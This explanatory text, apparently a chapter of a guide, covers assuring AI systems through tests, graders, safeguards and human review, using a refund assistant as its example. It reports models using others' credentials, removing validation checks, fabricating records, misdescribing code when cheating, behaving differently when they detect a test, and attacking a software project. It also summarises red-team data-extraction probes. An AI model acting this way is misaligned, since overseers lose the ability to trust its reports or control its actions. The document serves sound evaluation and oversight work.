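A high confidence score for the whole argument can be hard to justify because doubts about the individual claims accumulate. If three independent claims must all hold and the retailer is 95% confident in each, its confidence in all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the claims are not independent, it can add the three 5% doubts together, which leaves at least 85%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on a seven-part fragment of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident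 in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part, which they thought would be very hard to justify. Several separate lines of evidence for the same claim might make that confidence easier to reach.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another measure, which counts how many of the recorded defeaters someone has resolved. A team could resolve nine out of ten and still leave a serious one open, such as that the graders used the wrong policy. It could also improve the count by recording trivial doubts that it can easily answer. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, call this "defeater hacking" and admit that their own method does not prevent it.

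Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater. It records the affected claim, the reason for the doubt, its assumptions and severity, who raised it, when it applies, the response, and any remaining risk. They found that many published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work", which leaves nothing to investigate. In their example of a drone that must avoid other aircraft, the card specifies the conditions in which the drone's sensors disagree and records that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. They tried the cards on two systems and have not yet studied whether other people find them useful.

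### Linking claims to evidence

Each claim should point to dated evidence for one configuration, and each piece of evidence should state what it cannot support. Srivastava proposes attaching a configuration, an expiry date and a list of dependencies to every result. An entry for the claim about forbidden refunds might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 14 pays a forbidden refund on fewer than 1 in 100 English requests for up to $50, from 1 March to 29 May 2027 |
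| Evidence | 1,000 graded requests with 4 forbidden refunds; 95% upper bound 0.9% |
| Configuration | Version 14 |
| Date and expiry | 12 February 2027; 29 May 2027 |
| Depends on | Model, prompt, refund policy, order database |
| Cannot support | Claims about other languages, holiday traffic or deliberate attempts to deceive the assistant |
| Open defeater | Few of the requests came from customers using machine translation |

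Listing the dependencies means that a change invalidates only the evidence that relies on what changed. If the vendor updates the model, the retailer has to replace this result, but it can keep its test of the payment limit, which depends only on the payment service.

The "cannot support" row stops people from applying a good result to cases it doesn't cover. Someone who wants to add Spanish in April may remember only that the assistant "passed with 0.9%". *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proposal about the security of AI agents, likewise asks for a record of what lies outside the evidence. It also warns that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence. If a model graded the 1,000 requests, the entry should name that model, because its mistakes could affect the result.

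Cuneo and colleagues separate an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of what happened. For refunds, the retailer should rely on the payment service's log rather than on what the assistant wrote to the customer. They also rate whatever is meant to meet a requirement as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. On that scale, most controls in the prostate case were "not yet demonstrated" when Jia and colleagues published it. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate their method only with a fictional bank, and say nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

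For a few claims, a spreadsheet can hold these links. The retailer can check them by giving a colleague one claim and asking them to find the original test log, the configuration tested and any unresolved doubts. If the colleague has to ask the team that built the assistant, a link is missing.

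## Testing the system and reading the results

The 1,000 graded requests behind the claim about forbidden refunds are only one kind of evidence. The retailer can collect six kinds, listed here roughly from the furthest from real refund work to the closest:

| Source | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor results | The vendor runs the model on its own or public tasks | Whether the model is worth trying | How it behaves with the retailer's prompt, tools and policy |
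| Offline test | Version 14 decides past requests, and graders check its decisions | The error rate on requests like those in the log | Whether it handles a whole conversation |
| Simulated workflow | It talks to a simulated customer and uses copies of the order database and payment service | Mistakes in using tools or in the order of steps | How real customers behave |
| Adversarial test | Testers try to make it overpay, leak data or make promises | That a certain failure is possible | How often ordinary customers would cause it |
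| Running alongside staff | It records a decision on each live request, but only the staff's decision takes effect | How it would decide current requests | How customers would respond to its replies |
| Limited pilot | It serves a small group of real customers | Actual payments, refusals and complaints | Rare failures, and customers outside the group |

Vendor results cost the retailer nothing, but an automated score can differ a lot from the judgement of people who have to use or maintain the work. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study in which software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and accepted them at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automated benchmark score.

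An offline test is easy to repeat, which makes it good for comparing versions. Its main weakness is that the old conversations followed the questions staff asked. If version 14 would have asked for a photo of the damaged item but staff did not, the log contains no photo.

A simulated workflow can respond to such a question, and it also shows when the system reaches a correct result in the wrong way. For example, the assistant might pay the right refund before checking who the customer is. IMDA therefore advises testing whether an agent follows its procedure, calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and handles errors, as well as whether it finishes the task.

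Singapore's government and Google did this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent helped citizens apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had. Another agent had trouble copying long texts because it worked from screenshots. The testers noticed this because their test set used real prompts of very different lengths.

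### Attacks, live requests and pilots

Adversarial testing depends on the testers' imagination and patience. In another of IMDA's cases, the consultancy Knovel tested whether an internal assistant at the property company CDL would reveal business data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The testers used seven accounts and covered four areas of the business. From a restricted account, such as a property employee's, they asked increasingly indirect questions about other areas, such as a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those an authorised account received. They also gave the assistant partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

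AI developers now also use AI agents as attackers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user.

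The share of attacks that succeed does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. If 9 of 1,000 attacks on the refund assistant work, this does not mean that 0.9% of customer requests will cause a wrong payment, because most customers are not attacking it. But an attacker who finds one of the nine can repeat it. The retailer should fix each one, or show that a payment limit limits the loss from it, instead of averaging them into the error rate.

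Running the assistant alongside staff, often called shadow mode, tests it on this month's requests at no risk to customers. At 44 requests a day, the retailer would collect 1,000 in about 23 days. Staff should decide each request before they see the assistant's answer, or they may copy it.

Suppose the staff disagree with the assistant on 40 of 1,000 requests, and an experienced colleague finds the assistant right on 25 of them and the staff right on 15. The assistant has then made at least 15 mistakes. It may have made more, because both could be wrong on some of the other 960 requests. If the colleague checks 300 of those and finds no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate across the 960 is 1%, or about 10 more mistakes.

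Only a pilot shows what customers do with the answers. It can also reveal practical problems that no test set contains. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two AI coding assistants in October 2025, at first only for its own trained staff, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. IMDA reports that this phase uncovered faults in network settings and showed that constant approval requests were tiring the approvers. GovTech changed both before a wider release. IMDA gives no error or incident figures, so the case is better evidence that pilots find practical problems than that the assistants were safe.

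Pilot users are often unusual, too. GovTech's were trained developers, and a retailer that invites its most loyal customers will probably see fewer disputes than it would with others. Picking customers at random would avoid this, though it conflicts somewhat with letting people choose whether to take part.

### Why an average can hide a failing group

Suppose the retailer is thinking of adding Spanish and tests the assistant on 1,000 requests, 30 of them in Spanish (the figures are invented). It makes no mistakes. By the formula for clean trials, the upper bound for the whole set is 0.3%, but the bound for Spanish is much higher:

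1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The 970 English requests provide almost no evidence about how the assistant handles Spanish. An assistant that mishandled 5% of Spanish requests would still handle all 30 Spanish test requests correctly about 21% of the time. To bring the upper bound on the Spanish error rate below 1%, the retailer needs 299 Spanish requests handled without a mistake, the same number as for any other group.

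It can get them by deliberately testing more Spanish requests than their share of the traffic, but then it has to correct the overall average. Suppose the assistant fails on 2 of 500 English requests (0.4%) and 12 of 300 Spanish ones (4%). The plain average is 14 in 800, or 1.75%. If Spanish makes up 3% of real requests, the expected rate in use is

0.97 × 0.4% + 0.03 × 4% = 0.5%

The overall error rate looks acceptable, even though the rate for Spanish speakers is 4%, ten times the rate for English speakers. The retailer can use the overall rate to budget for losses, but it needs the Spanish rate to decide whether to offer the service in Spanish.

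Besides language, the retailer might look separately at requests with attachments, customers using machine translation, or orders with several items. The more groups it examines, the more likely at least one will look better than it is. With ten separate groups and a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 40%. Raising the confidence to 99.5% for each group would lower that chance to about 5%, but each group would then need 528 clean trials instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%.

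Few retailers have the resources to do that for every group. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few groups before the test, based on who would be hurt most and where failures seem likely. Suspicious results in the other groups justify a new test but aren't findings in themselves.

### Running the same test more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same request. If an assistant handles a request correctly 90% of the time, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so eight times in a row is

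0.9^8 = 43%

This matters when customers try again. Suppose the policy forbids a certain refund, but the assistant pays it 10% of the time. A customer who asks in eight separate conversations has a 57% chance of getting the money.

Two assistants that both average 90% can differ greatly in how often they succeed repeatedly, depending on whether their failures are independent between runs. Suppose one always gets the same nine out of ten requests right and the tenth wrong, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any request, independently on each run. For a randomly chosen request, the chance of eight correct runs in a row is 90% for the consistent assistant and 43% for the erratic one. The consistent assistant is also easier to manage, because the retailer can find the requests it always gets wrong and send them to staff.

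A single run of each request can't distinguish the two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose running each task several times and calculating

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of that task that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With enough runs, the consistent assistant would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. The measure ignores whether the results are good, so an assistant that fails everything also scores 1. It has to go alongside the error rate.

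Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires research with a web browser and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, including refunds and cancelled bookings. They ran every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, with deliberate tool failures and with changed data formats.

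Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy did. It rose moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Every model was inconsistent on some tasks it could solve, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A retailer that upgrades to a stronger model may therefore get fewer errors but more variation between runs.

Most models worked well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, but the effect varied greatly between models. This is a problem for a refund service because customers word the same request in many ways. A test set should therefore include several wordings of each important request.

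Rabanser and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was after every task. The newer models' confidence matched their success rates better, but that alone would not help the retailer decide which refunds to check. An assistant that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the good decisions from the bad ones. Recent models had generally improved at making this distinction in customer service but not on GAIA.

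The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all models.

These results come from only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and the customer-service set had just 26 tasks. Another AI model judged the rule violations. Stronger models have come out since and may well be more reliable. The retailer can't tell from these results how consistent its own assistant is, but they do suggest that a high accuracy score is a poor substitute for repeating the test. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency before moving an agent from a pilot to full use, but they leave each company to choose the levels.

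Repeated runs do not replace new requests, because ten runs of 100 requests still cover only 100 situations.

### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far assume that someone knows which decisions were wrong. With thousands of runs to grade, the retailer will probably use another AI model, which will mark some correct decisions as wrong and some wrong ones as correct.

Suppose the grader flags 2% of cases as failures. Staff have checked it against their own judgement and found that it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good decisions. If the true failure rate is r, the flagged share is 0.8r + 0.01(1 − r), so

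r = (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 1.3%

In 10,000 cases, this means about 127 real failures. The grader catches 101 of them and misses about 25. It also wrongly flags 99 good decisions, so about half of its flags are false alarms.

When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the grader's false-alarm rate. Suppose the 1% false-alarm rate came from 1,000 good decisions, 10 of which the grader wrongly flagged. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The estimated failure rate rises to 1.9% if the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, and falls to 0.3% if it is 1.8%. If the retailer's threshold is 1%, the same test result could mean a clear pass or a clear failure.

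Having people read every flagged case, 200 in this example instead of all 10,000, removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. If they also checked 300 of the 9,800 unflagged cases and found no failures, there could still be nearly 100 missed failures. The retailer should avoid this problem where it can by grading with ordinary software. A script can compare the amount in the payment log with the amount due under the policy and be right every time, provided the amount due is correct. IMDA similarly suggests fixed rules for checking tool calls, and models or people for judging free text.

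The answer key can also be wrong, even in tests that haven't been translated. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose significantly on the corrected set. The models also looked less overconfident, because a correct answer given with high confidence looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

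A model's explanation can mislead human graders. In a tentative test over a couple of days, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automated grader flagged some runs as cheating, but peralice skimmed the model's explanations and at first took these for false alarms. The code showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the model's descriptions differed from the ones it had used in its solutions. Graders at the retailer should therefore compare each decision with the order and payment records before they read the assistant's reasons.

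Those records must also contain enough information to judge the decision. Solozobov built 64 artificial cases in which an investigator has to establish, for example, who authorised an action and under which policy. In 75% of the cases, checking only that a log existed overstated what the log could prove. For a refund, the log must record at least the policy version, the delivery date the assistant saw and the amount paid.

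### The tender-evaluation case

Graders need a right answer, but some work doesn't have one. In the case study by Lee and colleagues, two people traditionally assess each bid for a government contract and then resolve any disagreements. A pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The model received the bid and the scoring criteria but no past decisions, because training on those would have inflated its agreement with people.

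Lee and colleagues had pairs of reviewers assess 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs made up of a person and the AI were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for pairs of two people. The researchers had set a limit of 5% and report with 95% confidence that the result stayed below it. They conclude that organisations can safely adopt the system alongside the existing process or as a partial replacement for it.

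Whether the 95% holds depends on what they counted. If each tender counts once, as either consistent or inconsistent, 2.8% of 200 would be 5.6 tenders, which is impossible. The nearest whole numbers are 5 and 6:

| Inconsistent tenders out of 200 | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 5.8% |

With either 5 or 6, the upper bound is above the limit, so the test would not have shown what the paper concludes.

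Lee and colleagues probably counted something else, such as scores on individual criteria. If each tender had five scores, 28 inconsistent scores out of 1,000 would give exactly 2.8%, with an upper bound of about 3.8%. That would support their conclusion only if the five scores were independent. A reviewer who misreads a bid may get several of its scores wrong, so 1,000 scores from 200 tenders carry less information than 1,000 separate cases. Lee and colleagues mention confidence intervals and a method for estimating them, but report neither the interval nor the counts, so a reader can't settle the question.

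The 5% limit also doesn't test the main claim, that the new process is at least as good as the old one. An AI-human rate of 4.9% would pass, even though it is more than 1.5 times the rate for two people. A direct test would set a limit on the difference between the two rates. The observed difference is 0.2 percentage points in the AI's favour. If each tender is counted once and the two sets of results are treated as independent, the uncertainty around that difference is about 3.3 points either way. The AI-human pairs could therefore be about 3 points worse than the human pairs, which would double the rate.

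Agreement between the AI and the human reviewer also doesn't show that their decisions are correct. If both favour well-written bids over cheaper ones of equal quality, they will agree on the wrong bid. The 2.8% of cases where they disagree could mostly involve small suppliers, which an average would hide. The AI's written assessment is also meant to help the reviewer. If reviewers read it before forming their own view, agreement will rise in live use without the decisions getting any better.

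Testers could get closer to measuring correctness by introducing errors that have a right answer even in a tender, such as removing a mandatory certificate from a bid or altering a total, and seeing who notices. Lee and colleagues' template for assurance cases goes further than their example by including stability when the wording changes, adversarial exercises and expert panels. They also measured fairness and the quality of the justifications, but they give figures only for inconsistency. Their case supports the modest claim that, on synthetic tenders, the AI seems about as consistent with a human reviewer as another human is. For a decision about public money, that is enough to justify running the AI alongside two human reviewers on real bids, but not nearly enough to justify removing one of them.

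### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests rely on the system behaving the same way in the test as in deployment. Recent models often detect that they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae, the test measured whether coding agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool. In 57% to 84% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

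All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The effect seemed to depend on which test they thought they were taking. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting planted instructions, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test and real cases match only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

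Other evidence suggests the opposite. In one of peralice's tasks, adding one line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that later Claude models attacked less in simulations but suspected a test more often, so the improvement may not carry over to real work.

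Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the situation wasn't real. Good behaviour should be interpreted more cautiously, at least when the model's reasoning mentions a test. This research mostly concerns agents with an opportunity to cheat or ignore a restriction, and it is less clear that recognising a test would change how an assistant reads a delivery date.

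The retailer can still make its tests harder to recognise. Infobae reports that models detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. Customers called "Test User 7" and orders that all cost $49.99 would be easy to spot. A team can also measure realism. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data.

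Running the assistant alongside staff lets the retailer compare its offline results with results on real requests. Suppose version 14 makes 4 mistakes in 1,000 offline requests and 16 in 1,000 live ones. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear about 1% of the time. The live requests may be harder, or the assistant may behave differently offline. The retailer can check by replaying the live requests several times in the offline setup. If the mistakes recur, the old test set was too easy. If they mostly disappear, something about the setup changes the assistant's behaviour, and the retailer should base its claim on the live results.

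## Showing that safeguards and human review work

The tests so far measure how often the assistant makes a mistake. Whether a mistake costs anyone money depends on the safeguards around the assistant, such as the filter on promises or the supervisor who approves second refunds.

Including a safeguard in the design does not show that it works. Someone may have switched the filter off, or set it to check only the first reply in each conversation. Until a test shows that the filter works, the retailer should estimate harm as if every promise reached a customer. That will often be too pessimistic, but assuming the filter works could hide a fault until a customer finds it.

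### Four steps of proof

Srivastava proposes four levels of proof for a safeguard. The supervisor's approval might climb them like this (the details are invented):

| Level | What someone has shown | The supervisor's approval |
|---|---|---|
| L0, present | The safeguard exists | The workflow includes an approval step |
| L1, designed | A review found that it works outside the model's judgement, that the model has no way around it, and that it fails safely | The payment service holds the refund until the supervisor approves it, and keeps holding it if the supervisor is away |
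| L2, observed | Its measured effect meets a threshold set in advance | Supervisors catch enough planted errors |
| L3, verified | An independent function or an outsider has verified that effect | Internal audit repeats the test |

Each level requires the ones below it. A safeguard that misses its threshold stays at L1, even if the team has tested it thoroughly. Srivastava requires L2 and expects L3 where a failure could have serious consequences.

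Independent testers will probably find faults that a team misses in its own safeguards. However, Srivastava lists this among the method's untested hypotheses, so the case for L3 currently rests more on common sense than on data.

### Measuring what a safeguard adds

To measure a safeguard's effect, testers cause the same kind of failure with the safeguard off and with it on, and count how often harm follows. They should do this in a copy of the workflow, where nobody loses real money.

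In Srivastava's hypothetical figures, 12 of 40 failures lead to harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it:

raw ratio = (1 ÷ 80) ÷ (12 ÷ 40) = 1.25% ÷ 30% = 0.04

The safeguard seems to remove 96% of the harm, but a single harmful case in 80 could be luck. A cautious comparison divides the upper bound with the safeguard by the lower bound without it:

cautious ratio = 6.8% ÷ 16.6% = 0.41

The test therefore supports only the claim that the safeguard removes at least 59% of the harm. With ten times as many trials and the same proportions, the cautious ratio would fall to about 0.09.

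The runs without the safeguard matter because 28 of those 40 failures did no harm anyway. Perhaps the order database rejected them. If the testers had skipped these runs, they would have credited the safeguard with work that another part of the system did.

Comparing runs shows a safeguard's effect only if the runs differ in nothing but the safeguard, which is rarely true of data from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manual approval, where users of the company's coding agent approve individual actions, with auto mode, where an automatic check reviews them. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users can choose their mode, so the groups may also have differed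 in skill or type of work.

A safeguard that acts after a mistake prevents a loss only if the mistake is detected, staff respond in time, and their response works. Suppose the retailer's daily audit detects 80% of wrong refunds, staff respond in time to 70% of those, and they recover the money in 70% of the cases they reach in time. The audit then prevents only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%, of the losses.

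Testers should also record how large the remaining losses are. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, a limit check cuts the chance that a failure does harm from 80% to 1%, but the average harm rises from 60 to 70 units because the cases that get through are the larger ones. With failures in 4% of sessions, the check still cuts the expected loss per session from 1.92 units to 0.028.

### Safeguards that fail together

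Two safeguards are less than the sum of their parts if they miss the same errors. Suppose the filter misses 10% of unauthorised promises and a later audit misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

If the audit misses everything that the filter misses, the joint miss rate is 10%, or 100 out of 1,000 promises instead of 20. The rate can't be higher, because the filter catches the other 90%, and it could be zero if the two never missed the same promise. Srivastava advises using the whole range from zero to 10% unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

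An experiment by Anthropic provides a rough test of whether human reviewers and an automatic check miss dangerous commands independently. The company had 1,053 paid testers review an agent's commands, and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these dangerous commands, the testers approved 910 and auto mode's automatic check allowed 116. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands, but both missed 110. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked, so adding a human reviewer to the check would have helped very little.

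AI checkers also share blind spots. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best of several AI systems found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 comments on 82 papers. The AI reviewers' comments overlapped with each other far more than the human reviewers' did. A second AI checker will therefore probably add less than a second person who scores equally well alone.

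Joint failures in a workplace often have a mundane cause:

| Shared cause | What fails together | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | The assistant and the model that audits it misread the same policy clause | Have staff or another vendor's model do the audit |
| One credential | A stolen administrator's password can both raise the refund limit and silence the alert | Use separate logins |
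| One tired reviewer | The supervisor who approves refunds all day also audits them at six o'clock | Give the audit to someone else |
| One outage | The approval queue and the alerts stop at the same time | Have the payment service refuse refunds when it can't reach the queue |

The last arrangement follows IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when approval breaks down. Separating the causes makes independence more plausible but doesn't prove it. As proof, Srivastava wants a test in which both safeguards are under strain.

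### The argument over human approval

Organisations rely heavily on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended primarily on human evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major agent platforms have independently settled on structured human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard behind every legal regime it covers, including the EU's data protection law and AI Act.

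There are good reasons for this. A supervisor may recognise an odd request that no rule anticipated, and can answer for the decision afterwards.

Critics reply that approval often becomes a formality. The World Economic Forum, which itself recommends human checkpoints, warns that they turn into routine approvals when there are more actions than people can review carefully. Reviewers may also lack the expertise to judge what the agent did. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring human oversight doesn't prove that anyone exercises it.

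Srivastava gives no credit for human involvement alone. Reviewers have to catch planted errors at a realistic workload, and if they can't block or reverse an action, Srivastava treats the claim that they provide oversight as refuted, whatever their score. This seems right, because the retailer can measure how much a particular group of supervisors catches. The same test could help show whether the officials who use hiring tools in American agencies review each applicant independently.

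### What experiments on reviewers have found

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Expertise reduces but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

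In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether a tissue measurement was above 25%, then saw the AI's advice. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in only 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. The 7% is a share of all assessments made with AI, while the radiologists' figures cover only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The pathologists also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, which may have made them less likely to follow wrong advice.

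Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The group offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while the group offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors used the advice.

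Approving an agent's actions differs from making a diagnosis because the reviewer may have no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of those that went too far.

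That figure partly reflects actions that people may have welcomed. Of the 34 participants in this group, 30 allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%, which is still high for actions like reading bank transactions.

Yan's results also cast some doubt on the common advice to show reviewers fewer prompts. Another group set standing rules in advance, which cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were shown. The groups differed in other ways too, so the smaller number of prompts may not explain the approval rate. Participants in every group felt they had a high degree of control.

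People seem to tire during longer sessions. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in replacing these prompts. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, so developers at work might do better. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

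Reviewers often can't tell that they are missing errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people completing programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones, while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

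Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also describes this as a general weakness of oversight research. The catch rates vary too much for the retailer to use one of them, so it has to measure its own.

### Planting errors in the queue

In a seeded-error test, someone adds known errors to a reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer catches. At the retailer, a colleague could write refund proposals that break the policy in realistic ways, for example by using the dispatch date instead of the delivery date. The payment service must recognise the planted proposals and never pay them, even if the supervisor approves them. Supervisors should know that such tests happen, but not which proposals are planted.

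The planted errors should be nearly as rare as real ones, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because a majority is usually wrong when its members are wrong more often than right. A rule that lets any single reviewer stop a refund would avoid that problem but cause more false alarms.

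Practising on items with more errors than real work contains can help reviewers miss fewer errors. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the images that gave workers feedback, while keeping it at 20% in the real work. The workers then missed fewer cancerous cells. The retailer could train its supervisors with such a mix, but testing them with it would overstate how well they perform in real work.

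The larger European retailer in the earlier example could double its acceptance threshold if it showed that staff correct at least half of all errors. If it plants 60 errors, staff have to catch at least 37 to show this with 95% confidence. Catching exactly 30 would put the estimate at half, but the true rate could easily be lower. With 600 approvals a day, the retailer would need ten working days to plant all 60 errors if it put one in 1% of approvals.

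Srivastava also wants a limit on how often reviewers reject correct proposals. A supervisor who refused every refund would catch all 60 planted errors but would also wrongly deny refunds to hundreds of customers.

### Override rates and response times

Records of ordinary work take less effort to collect than results from planted errors, but they are harder to interpret. The override rate is the share of proposals that a reviewer rejects or changes. IMDA treats a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate.

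Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds and a graded sample suggests that about 20 are wrong. If the supervisor overrides 3, they have caught at most 3 of the 20. If they override 40, they may have caught all 20 errors or none. The override rate can therefore reveal poor review when it is low, but it can't establish that review is good. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which would be reasonable if 97% of the commands were safe. The planted commands are much better evidence that users approve prompts without checking them.

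IMDA also recommends tracking response times. If a careful colleague needs 90 seconds to check a refund and the median approval takes six seconds, the supervisor probably isn't checking. A long response time is weak evidence of checking, because the supervisor may have been answering the phone.

### How much time reviewers have

The retailer can calculate whether careful review is possible before it tests anyone. Suppose two reviewers handle 600 approvals a day and each has six working hours:

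2 × 6 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 600 = 72 seconds per item

Two reviewers handling 600 requests a day have 72 seconds for each request, provided that requests arrive evenly and neither reviewer is ill. With one reviewer away, the time falls to 36 seconds. If a proper check takes three minutes, two reviewers can do 240 a day, and 600 would require five reviewers.

Shorter checks probably catch fewer errors, though the clearest measurement is of an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked short financial briefs that each contained one planted error. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure in the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine.

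Overloaded reviewers may also stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105, and in 80 of these the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Other reports involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

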